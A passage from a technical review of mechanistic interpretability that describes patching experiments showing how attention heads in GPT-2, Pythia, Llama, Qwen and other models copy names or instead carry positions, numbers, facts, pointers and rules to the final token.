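| S-inhibition | Last token | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | Last token | "Mary" | Raise Mary's logit |
| Negative name mover | Last token | "Mary" | Lower Mary's logit |
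| Backup name mover | Last token | Various names | Take over when the name movers are absent |

The S in S-inhibition stands for subject, since John is the subject of the second clause. The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the three name movers are in layers 9 and 10.

Path patching identified the name movers by their direct effect on the logits. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When a name received more attention, the heads wrote more strongly in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. Together with the copying scores, these results support the explanation that the heads attend to the correct name and copy it.

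The S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend. On average, they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", and they change the name movers' queries at the last token. When Wang and colleagues replaced the information sent along this route with that from sentences about unrelated people, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

### Making the circuit copy the wrong name

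Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid. To separate the two signals, the researchers ran the model on an altered sentence and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from that run into the original run.

In the donor sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is still the name to avoid, but he first appears where Mary does in the original sentence. Patching from this donor preserves the token signal and reverses the position signal. Other donors used random names or swapped the two people's roles.

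| Token signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means the model gives John a higher logit than Mary on average. Reversing the position signal alone makes the value negative, even though the token signal still marks John as the name to avoid. With both signals reversed, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it almost as strongly as they normally copy "Mary".

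A simple formula approximates all six results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

The position value is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. The token value can also be 1 or −1, and it is 0 for a random name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. By this estimate, the position signal accounts for about 70% of the preference for Mary.

The researchers suspect that the signal mainly encodes the distance between the two mentions of John, though they did not work out its exact form. It does not seem to encode an absolute position in the sentence. When the donor sentences had longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions, the patch left the average logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56.

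### What the circuit leaves out

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues classified eight of these as backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers, two attended equally to both people and copied both names, and the other two attended mainly to one of the mentions of John. The researchers suspected that dropout had produced the backups, but compensation also occurs in models trained without dropout, as noted earlier.

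The 26 heads together reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when some combinations of heads were removed from both the circuit and the full model, their logit differences differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also includes the MLPs without explaining what they do. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them made the model unable to perform the task.

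The explanation did lead to a correct prediction about errors. If the model rejects a name because it appears twice, repeating the correct name should make errors more common. In one example, a sentence saying that Mary had a good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, so Mary also appears twice. On sentences like this, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding another mention of John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%.

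Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers make the model less confident, so that its mistakes add less to the training loss. In 2024, McDougall and colleagues gave a broader account, which they called copy suppression. As *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) summarizes it, such heads can reduce support for tokens that earlier components have promoted.

Dahiya and Blondin examined when copying and suppression develop during training, using the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models tend to choose the repeated name over the correct one. At its lowest point, the smallest model chooses the correct name only 31.7% of the time, even though it is getting better at predicting text in general.

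In the fully trained 160M model, the head that contributes most to suppressing the repeated name puts 0.934 of its attention on the second "John" and lowers John's logit directly. At the low point, the same head puts less than 0.01 of its attention there and has almost no direct effect. When the researchers copied its final weights into the early model, the average logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

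A model can therefore favour Mary by lowering John's logit directly or by shifting a copying head's attention away from John. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads mainly shift attention, so the details of its circuit may not apply to Pythia.

### Predictions for location and token

We can test the copying explanation with two predictions from the formula for a head's output. Suppose the recipient contains the names Mary, John and Tom, and the head has the attention weights from the worked case. One donor has the same names in the same places but a different question, so the head attends to John with weight 0.9. Another donor has the original question but has Ann in Mary's place, so the head attends to Ann with weight 0.9.

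| Patch | Added to Mary | Added to John | Added to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attention weights, different question | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Values, different question | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attention weights, different name | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Values, different name | 0 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

In the attention patch, the head keeps the recipient's values, so it copies whichever of the recipient's names it now attends to. This patch should produce the whole effect if only the answer's location changes. In the value patch, the head attends to the same place but receives a different name, so this patch should produce the whole effect if only the token at that location changes.

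The predictions are exact only if the head's other inputs stay the same. In a real model, replacing Mary with Ann also changes the key at that position, so the attention may shift a little. Swapping Mary and John instead of changing the question would change both the location of the answer and the values at the two positions, so the researcher would need to patch the attention and the values together to transfer the donor's answer.

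When both halves differ, their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. This can happen, for example, if a head's contribution to the logit difference is an attention weight multiplied by the effect of the source token.

| Run | Attention × source effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Donor's attention only | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Donor's values only | 0.2 × 4 | 0.8 |
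| Both from the donor | 0.9 × 4 | 3.6 |

The two patches recover 21% and 18% of the gap separately, and another 62% appears only when the researcher applies both (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Incomplete recovery from either patch alone therefore doesn't refute copying.

The experiment with position signals in GPT-2 small supports the prediction about location. The names in the recipient's sentence did not change, but information that redirected the name movers' attention made them copy John. To test both halves directly, a researcher has to patch the queries and values of the same heads.

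### Patching queries and values in a vision-language model

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, did this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. The image is a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the prompt asks for the letter inside a particular shape. The donor and recipient have different images and ask about shapes in different panels.

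Suppose the donor's answer is in panel 5 and the recipient's is in panel 2. If the queries determine the location, patching the donor's queries into the recipient should make the model output the letter in the recipient's panel 5, which is neither prompt's correct answer. If the values supply the content, patching in the donor's image values instead should make the model output the letter in the donor's panel 2.

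The researchers found the relevant heads by patching the queries at the last token, one head at a time, for all 1,152 heads. They then patched the 32 strongest together on 500 new pairs.

| Patch in the 32 heads | Predicted answer | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Recipient's letter in the donor's panel | 74.0% |
| Image values | Donor's letter in the recipient's panel | 93.7% |

Both patches mostly gave the predicted letter. Patching the queries of the same number of random heads in the same layers never did. The two patches are the clearest check of the location and token predictions, because each leads to a letter that the other would not produce.

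Swapping the whole residual stream at the last token after layers 23 to 29 transferred the panel's location, and the model answered with the recipient's letter at that location. From layer 30 onwards, the swap transferred the donor's finished answer in at least 95% of cases. The location reaches the last token first, and the heads then use it to retrieve the letter.

When the heads were blocked from attending to the image, the model still answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, because tokens between the name of the shape and the end of the prompt also held information about the letter. Blocking this second route as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

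The experiment supports the division between QK and OV more strongly than it supports direct copying. A position in an image has no token in the model's vocabulary, so there is no logit for the heads to raise. The heads retrieve visual content, and later components help turn it into a word.

### Replacing only the value at the source

One way to test whether an attention head copies a name is to replace the value vector at that name's token with one from a different name, leaving the head's queries and keys unchanged. The attention weights then stay the same, but if the head copies, its output should shift to the new name.

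Dahiya and Blondin ran this test at the early stage when the Pythia models still preferred the repeated name. They first selected heads whose outputs made the model's preference worse. They used separate names and sentences for selection and evaluation. In the released 160M model, 21 of the 144 heads passed the selection.

The recipient prompt mentioned John twice and Mary once. The donor prompt was the same except that "Mary" replaced the first "John". At that position, the researchers replaced only the selected heads' value vectors with those from the donor. The words in the recipient prompt, including the second "John", stayed the same.

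The measured margin was the correct name's logit minus the higher of the repeated name's logit and an unrelated name's logit. This margin rose at the low point of every model tested.

| Model | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| 160M, trained separately | +0.412 |
| 160M, released version | +0.972 |
| 410M | +0.596 |
| 1B | +0.212 |

All the 95% intervals were above zero. A larger margin alone would be weak evidence of copying, because the patch could produce one just by removing support for John. Dahiya and Blondin also report that the heads' combined contribution moved away from John and towards the substituted name. This shift supports copying, because damage to the original value would not explain why support moved to the substituted name in particular.

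The test applies to a group of heads early in training, and their copying makes the answer worse. A head can copy a token reliably without helping the model choose the right one.

### OV effects without copying

An OV patch can also account for most of an effect when the head doesn't copy anything. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each either B or C, and measured its preference between the answers "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They wanted to find which heads change this preference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

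They searched for influential heads separately for four arrangements of the symbols. Removing the outputs of the selected heads (1 to 12, depending on the arrangement) at the last token eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. Doing the same at the symbols' positions eliminated at most 5.9%.

For some of the selected heads, they then patched the attention pattern and the OV output separately. The match score is 1 if a patch reproduces the full effect of changing the counts and 0 if it does no better than the unpatched run.

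| Arrangement | Number of heads | QK only | OV only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating, then the surplus | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| All Cs first | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In three arrangements, the OV patch reproduced most of the effect. This fits the prediction about tokens, since changing the counts replaces Cs with Bs at many positions. When all the Cs came first, the QK patch also had a large effect, and the heads' attention to the C symbols shifted.

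Li and colleagues warn that the two scores do not divide the effect into separate shares. They add up to more than 1 in every row, and to 1.33 in the last. A QK score of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that attention is responsible for 35% of the effect.

The symbols in the prompt do not include "various" or "successful". Heads that copied Bs would raise the logit of B, so the OV weights of these heads must instead turn information about the symbols into a preference between those two words, directly or through later components. The researchers also selected heads using the letters A and B as the possible answers, but they report the split between QK and OV only for heads from the main experiment.

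The study also shows how changes in attention can mislead. With all the Bs first, the selected head's attention to Bs rose by 0.42 relative to its attention to Cs. A head could show this difference without changing its attention to any position. If it always spread 42% of its attention evenly over the 200 symbols, changing the symbols at 100 positions would be enough to raise its total attention to Bs from 10.5% to 31.5% and lower its attention to Cs by the same amount.

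### Blocking attention in Qwen3-8B

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which routes a model needs to repeat a name from its prompt. The experiments used the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base and 100 names in five types of prompt. A typical prompt states that Einstein is my friend and asks for my friend's name.

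One way to block a route is to set the attention weight from one token to another to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. In the worked case with three names, blocking Mary this way leaves John and Tom with weights of 0.05 and contributions of 0.2 each. Blocking Mary before the softmax would instead increase their weights and contributions tenfold, to 0.5 and 2 each.

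In one experiment, the last token could take information from the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The researchers transferred the name's vector into the window, then moved the last token's resulting vector into a run whose prompt had a different token in place of the name. Other words in the prompt could not attend to the name and pass its content to the last token.

Windows in the first half of the model never recovered the right person's name. In the second half, windows around layer 20 and near the end recovered it most often, while layers around 24 contributed little. With larger windows, the highest success rate approached 100%. Blocking attention to the name in windows of 8 layers also caused the most failures in the same two regions, so these layers were generally necessary as well as sufficient.

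The sufficiency result applies to an easier selection of prompts. The researchers used four of the five prompt types and only single-token names. They also excluded cases in which the model gave a wrong name or malformed text once the other words could no longer attend to the name. They counted any name for the right person as a success, even if it was not the name in the prompt.

In one experiment, the last token could attend to the name at every layer, but the other words in the prompt could not. Almost half the answers identified the right person with different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". A head that only raised the logit of the attended token would not produce "George", so the model must have recovered something about the person's identity as well as the written name.

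For two types of prompt, blocking the other words also produced many wrong names and answers that were not names. In these cases, the last token attended much less to the original name in the late layers. When its attention weights were restored to their values from before the blocking, the model identified the right person in almost every case, though sometimes by a different name.

In these prompts, the other words mainly helped the model retrieve the name from its original position, rather than storing copies of it. To test this, the researchers let the other words attend to the name but blocked the last token from doing so, and almost all the answers were then wrong. Descriptions such as "a physicist" did sometimes carry enough information to identify the person.

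The results support the idea that late attention helps with copying, but they do not identify which heads copy. Blocking the route from the name to the last token removes everything that travels along it, including the person's identity, the exact spelling and any information that later heads use to find the name again.

### Why attention and copying scores are not enough

A high attention weight shows that a head attends strongly to a position, but the head's effect on the output also depends on its OV weights. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to Mary much as the name movers do, but they lower her logit. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the copying score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

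Selecting heads by attention can also miss some that matter. Gandikota and colleagues selected 32 heads by causal effect and compared them with the top 100 heads from an earlier study, which had selected heads by attention. Of the 32 heads, 23 were among the 100. Patching the queries gave the predicted letter in 74.0% of cases with the 32 heads and 64.2% with the 100. Patching the values gave it in 93.7% and 50.0% of cases, respectively. Part of the gap may come from a difference in task, because the earlier study used descriptions of comic panels.

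A high copying score has the opposite limitation, because it is calculated as if the head attended fully to the token. Several backup heads in GPT-2 small can copy names but contribute little while the name movers are working. A head can also copy in one context and do something else in another.

The induction heads in the same model are an example. They copy the expected token in repeated random sequences, but in the sentence about Mary and John they attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". Copying that word would not help the model answer "Mary".

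Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the induction heads and the duplicate token heads together. Using outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. In this task, both kinds of head mainly supply a location, although the induction heads pass a standard test for copying.

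For a particular prompt, replacing the attended name's value vector with a new name's, while holding the head's attention fixed, and measuring each name's logit separately gives stronger evidence. In the worked case, replacing Mary's value vector with Ann's should lower Mary's logit by 3.6 and raise Ann's by 3.6. If Mary's logit falls but Ann's does not rise, the experiment shows that the head raised Mary's logit, but not that it copies whichever name it attends to.

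## Attention heads that bring something other than the finished answer

When a model completes "42 + 20 =" with "62", attention must have brought information about the two numbers to the last token. But no head can have copied "62", because the prompt doesn't contain it. Many factual answers don't appear in the prompt either. Even when the answer does appear, a head may bring only its position in a list, or a rule for choosing it, which later components use to produce the answer.

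Patching such a head can change the answer just as patching a copying head does, so it takes further tests to tell them apart.

### Numbers that the model has yet to add

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched one attention or MLP output at a time between arithmetic questions, mainly in GPT-J. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11–18 and MLPs around layer 20.

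They then chose pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that holds the result should contain much the same information in both runs, so patching it should have little effect. A component that holds the numbers being added should still differ between the runs.

In GPT-J, the MLPs in the upper half of the model at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the results differed, but only 4.4% when they were the same. Three other models showed similar drops. The attention effect kept its shape across layers, peaking at layer 13 in both cases. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that the MLPs there compute the result.

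If an attention patch transferred both numbers completely, the answer would still be 32 and the patch would have no effect. The patches did have an effect, so they probably transferred only some of the information. For example, if the model had 25 from the donor and 18 from the recipient, it would tend towards 43, which would lower the probability of 32.

When the two results are equal, the score used in the study simplifies to

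effect = (x + 1/x − 2) / 2

where x is the answer's probability after the patch divided by its probability before. Halving the probability and doubling it both give 0.25. A patch that merely disturbed the model would also get a positive score, so this test alone doesn't show that the attention output holds the numbers.

Other tasks support the account of the MLPs, because the late MLPs at the last token matter most when GPT-J has to calculate. They accounted for 8.7% of the total MLP effect when the model only had to retrieve a number stated in the prompt, and 4.2% when it answered factual questions.

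### A model restricted to two layers of communication

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested the same account by removing most of the communication between tokens. It started with Llama-3-8B and sums of the form A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100. The restricted model works in three stages.

1. Waiting. For the first 15 layers, no token receives information about the particular numbers at other tokens.
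2. Transfer. In the next two layers, the last token can attend to every earlier token, while the earlier tokens can attend only to themselves.
3. Calculation. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token can also attend only to itself.

In the last two stages, every token can still attend to the marker at the start of the text, because removing that attention ruins the model's performance.

The waiting stage uses a method called context-aware mean ablation. It replaces each token's vector after layer 15 with an average:

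replacement at token t = average vector at t over prompts with the same token at t

For the 20 in "42 + 20 + 15", the average covers sums in which 20 is the second number and the first number varies. The result can still represent 20 as the second number in a sum, but it carries no information about 42. The other two stages use attention-based peeking, which blocks a token from attending to certain positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

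The restricted model solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the intact model solved. Performance collapsed if the waiting stage lasted one layer longer or if the transfer stage had only one layer.

This is strong evidence against copying a finished sum, at least in the restricted model. No earlier token receives information about more than one of the numbers, so none can compute even 42 + 20. All the addition has to happen at the last token, using numbers that attention brings to it.

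The same restrictions worked less well for some other operations. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the intact model that the restricted version also solved.

| Problem | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
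| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

The figure for A − B + C may be low because the original model's method was unreliable. The intact Llama-3-8B solved only 29.6% of those problems.

The restricted Llama-3-8B's accuracy also depended on how the problem was worded. It solved every problem of the form "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% of addition problems about two people's cookies and 0.1% of addition problems written as Python code. The intact model solved nearly all of the cookie and Python problems. In those prompts, the earlier tokens probably have to exchange information before the last token can use it. Pythia and GPT-J needed seven and eight transfer layers, and even then their restricted versions solved only 62.0% and 64.7% of the A + B problems that the intact models solved.

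### Which heads bring the numbers

A restricted model may solve a task differently from the intact one, so Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the intact Llama-3-8B. They blocked the last token's attention to every other token except the start marker, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 affected all but two tasks.

Layers here are numbered from zero, so layer 16 is the 17th layer, the boundary in Yan's addition experiments. Yan's swaps did not show whether the vector at that point held the sum or the numbers still to be added. Results from the restricted model suggest that it held the numbers, and they also show that the layer before the boundary contributes.

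Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them. Mamidanna and colleagues removed the least important head, measured the rest again and repeated the process. For A + B + C, they could remove 59 heads and keep an accuracy of 95.5% in the restricted model and 98.8% in the intact one. The same five heads remained in both. Three of them each attend mainly to a different number:

| Head | Attends from the last token to |
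|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | The first number |
| Layer 15, head 13 | The second number |
| Layer 15, head 3 | The third number |

When the researchers projected the last token's vector onto the vocabulary, the correct sum did not reliably appear among the top three tokens until around layer 24. A projection can miss a sum stored in another form, but the delay fits the view that the later layers still have to calculate the sum.

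Suppose the prompt is "42 + 20 + 15". A head that brings 42 to the last token might also raise the logit of "42", and so pass a copying test. To check whether the model uses the number as an input, a researcher could replace the value vector at 42 with the one for 52, in the head that attends to the first number. If the head supplies an input, the answer should rise from 77 to 87. If it only copies, the patch should raise the logit of "52". Mamidanna and colleagues infer what the heads carry from their attention and from the effect of removing them, which is less direct than swapping values.

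The averaging method also relies on each number being a single token. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so testing them would require modifying the method.

### A fact drawn from the subject

A model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" can't copy the answer either. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 such facts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only facts that the model completed correctly.

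Their main method was attention knockout, which blocked the last token's attention to chosen positions, also by setting the scores to minus infinity before the softmax. They blocked every head in nine neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 XL, and in five in GPT-J. Blocking a single layer would be a weaker test, because the information could already have reached the last token through an earlier layer.

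Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The effects came in a similar order when the prompt arranged the subject and the relation differently. Geva and colleagues propose three steps.

1. Early MLPs add many properties of the subject to the vector at its last token.
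2. Attention brings the relation, such as ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in higher layers uses the relation to extract the right property from the subject.

To test the first step, they projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, almost half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing the early MLP outputs at that position cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

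For the last step, they checked whether the highest-scoring token in an attention output at the prediction position was the model's eventual answer. This was true in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%.

The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention output. The attention sublayer had therefore selected one property from the many in that vector.

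A head's own weights can also hold part of the association. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that at least one head's OV weights scored highest for one of the subject's tokens. If attending to "Beats" raises the score of "Apple" rather than "Beats", the head fails the copying test for "Beats" even though it supplies the answer.

One could say that such a head copies a property already stored at the subject, but in a looser sense, because its output need not match any token in the prompt. Swapping in the subject's value vector from "YouTube is owned by" should make the head support "Google", whereas a head that copied its source token would support "YouTube".

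In 2024, Chughtai and colleagues revised part of this account, arguing that several partial contributions add up to the answer, so no single head has to extract the finished fact. For a prompt about the Colosseum's country, some heads raise the scores of countries in general and others raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, so "Italy" gets support from both.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) questions the role of the early MLPs, because in Qwen-based models early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. The study blocked the output of each kind of sublayer directly, because it found that an earlier method did not suppress attention's influence enough. The finding changes the account of how a model builds the subject's vector, but not the idea that later attention layers read from it.

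### A place in a list

In multiple-choice questions, a head can copy a letter but still depend on a more abstract signal to find it. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. These heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit.

The OV half of such a head behaves much like a copying head. For the QK half, Lieberum and colleagues examined what the queries and keys have in common and found that both partly represent an item's place in a list, such as the third option. They could compress the queries, keys and values into much smaller subspaces without losing performance on ordinary questions labelled A to D.

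When they replaced the usual labels with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour. The heads may therefore also use what the model knows about the letters A to D. Ordinary questions can't separate the two explanations, because the third option is always labelled C. Unusual labels, such as the Q, Z, R and X that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

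### Pointers to people and objects

Models also have to track which details in a text belong together. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a container with a drink. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters appeared to give the characters, objects and states markers that record their order.

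To answer a question about a character's belief, the model first retrieves the marker for the right state, then uses it as a pointer to find the state's token. Attention therefore acts twice at the end of the prompt, and only the second step copies the word. A patch between the two steps should transfer the answer's position, and the model should then copy the word at that position in the recipient's story.

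*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) shows that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list as the number of pairs grows. Models supplement it by searching for the entity using the item paired with it, and by using a pointer to the entity itself. This pattern was consistent across nine models and ten tasks.

An invented example shows how a swap could separate these mechanisms. In the donor text, Ann loves pie, Tom loves jam, Joe loves tea and Sue loves rice, and the question is who loves pie. In the recipient text, Tom loves tea, Joe loves pie, Ann loves jam and Sue loves rice, and the question is who loves rice.

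| Content of the donor's vector | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first place in the list | Tom |
| The item "pie" | Joe |
| A pointer to Ann | Ann |
| The finished answer, "Ann" | Ann |

A researcher can separate the last two by replacing Ann with Max in the recipient text. A pointer to Ann then has no target, but a vector that holds the finished answer should still produce "Ann". If the model uses a mixture, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, several of these names may gain probability at once.

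### A rule without its tokens

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026, workshop paper) studies how models learn a simple pattern from three-token examples. The last token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. The prompt ends with the first two tokens of a new example.

The study builds on a circuit that Yang, Campbell and colleagues described in 2025. Heads at the third token of each example turn the tokens into abstract variables. At the last token of the prompt, "symbolic induction" heads determine which variable comes next, and retrieval heads then find the token that variable refers to.

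Wessel copied the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples (donors) into prompts with one example (recipients). Some donors shared tokens with the recipient, while others followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. If the heads' outputs contained a finished answer, a donor with different tokens would supply a word that is useless in the recipient. The table gives the accuracy under the ABA rule.

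| Patch | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 16.5% | 27.0% |
| Donor with shared tokens | 83.0% | 70.5% | 82.5% |
| Donor with different tokens | 83.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Random heads | 66.5% | 9.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the donor's tokens made no difference. In Gemma and Qwen, donors with different tokens gave 69% and 52% of the improvement, so these heads also seem to carry some information about particular tokens.

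A recipient with one example already shows the rule, so the patch may only have strengthened it. Recipients with no examples are a stricter test, because their two tokens fit either rule. In Llama, patching from donors with different tokens raised accuracy on these recipients from 2.5% to 38.5% under ABA and from 1.0% to 38.0% under ABB, so the rule must have come from the donor. In Qwen, the same test under ABA raised accuracy only from 0% to 1%.

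Another experiment shows that the rule still has to be turned into a token. Wessel averaged the output of each of 29 heads in Gemma and inserted the sum of these averages, multiplied by 25, at the last token of prompts without examples. Accuracy under ABA rose from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the nine retrieval heads were switched off at that position. A random vector of the same length gave 0%. Copying therefore probably does occur in this task, but one set of heads brings the rule and another fetches the token.

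### A difference to add to the last number

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that combines retrieval with calculation. The model receives sequences of 29 numbers in which no number repeats but the differences between neighbours do. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 and ends with 444, 450. The last difference, +6, also occurred between 411 and 417, where −8 followed it. The next number should therefore be 450 − 8 = 442.

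The recipient sequence consisted only of 100s. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the vector at one earlier token with the corresponding vector from the donor sequence, in a chosen layer and all the layers above it. They also gave the last token the donor's queries, so that it would attend to the same positions as in the donor. The copied vector could contain one of three things, and each would lead to a different answer.

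| What attention brings from 409 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The number at that position | 409 |
| The donor's finished answer | 442 |
| The difference, −8 | 92 |

They measured the probability of the last option, 100 plus the donor's difference. This probability rose sharply when they patched the position that held the relevant difference (409 in this example) from about layer 14 upwards. The model had evidently retrieved a difference and added it to the recipient's last number, since the answer 92 does not follow from either sequence alone.

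The patch supplied the donor's queries, so it tested what the model retrieves, not how it finds the right place. In a further test, the researchers swapped the keys at 417 and 409. This shifted probability towards 456, the result of adding 6, but 442 remained more likely.

The finding also applies only to the model's successes, because the patching experiments used 100 sequences that the model had predicted without error. Over 10,000 sequences, its average error was 4.27. The intended differences ranged from −9 to 9, excluding 0, so if all of them were equally common, always repeating the last number would give an average error of 5. The reported R² of 0.996 is high mainly because the numbers range up to 999 and each is close to the one before. The patching shows that the model can retrieve and add a difference, but not that it does so reliably.

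### A preference between valid answers

Some prompts have no single correct answer. In the preprint *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked models to choose a number and studied one prompt in detail: "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Qwen3-4B chose 17. Increasing the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29, just before the answer, changed the choice to 15.

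Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, and both answers start with 1. Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The text was then identical in the two runs, so the edit could affect the second digit only through attention to the edited position.

They measured the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5 after the first digit. The edit lowered this value by 0.420, from +0.390 to −0.030. To find which heads read the altered position, they ran attention in layers 32 and 33 with the value vectors from the unedited run, then copied the resulting head outputs from layer 33 into the edited run.

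Head 26 alone moved the difference by 0.153, enough to restore 17. This was 82% of the effect of all the heads in layer 33, but only 36% of the full effect of the original edit, so most of the full effect travelled by other routes.

Patching the other 31 heads in the layer together also restored 17, although it moved the difference by only 0.034. The edited run was so close to a tie that this small shift was enough.

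Freezing the MLPs in the last two layers showed where the difference between the patches came from.

| Change in favour of 7 | Head 26 | Other 31 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Full effect | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Full effect with the last two MLPs frozen | 0.033 | 0.031 |

The two patches wrote towards 7 almost equally strongly, but later MLPs greatly amplified the effect of head 26. The head seems to carry a signal that these MLPs turn into a stronger preference. The prompt contains no 7 or 5 for the head to copy.

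Huang and Liu selected this unusual prompt because it was the only one of their 18 in which a tested edit changed the most likely number. The model's original preference for 17 over 15 on this prompt was 0.390, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 prompts. On another prompt, the same neuron and head had measurable effects, but the answer stayed at 17. The experiment traces an artificial edit, so it doesn't show where the model's ordinary preference for 17 comes from.

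### Observations that separate these cases from copying

| What attention brings | Observation that plain copying of the answer would not explain |
|---|---|
| Numbers to add | The model can still add when no earlier token has information about more than one of the numbers |
| A fact about the subject | The attention output favours a token that is absent from the prompt and ranks low at the source |
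| A place in a list | After a swap, the model gives the recipient's item at the donor's place |
| A pointer to an entity | The swap works only if the recipient's text mentions that entity |
| A rule | A donor with entirely different tokens still improves the answer |
| A difference between numbers | The model adds the donor's difference to the recipient's last number |
| A preference | The head changes the choice between two digits that are both absent from the prompt, mostly through later MLPs |
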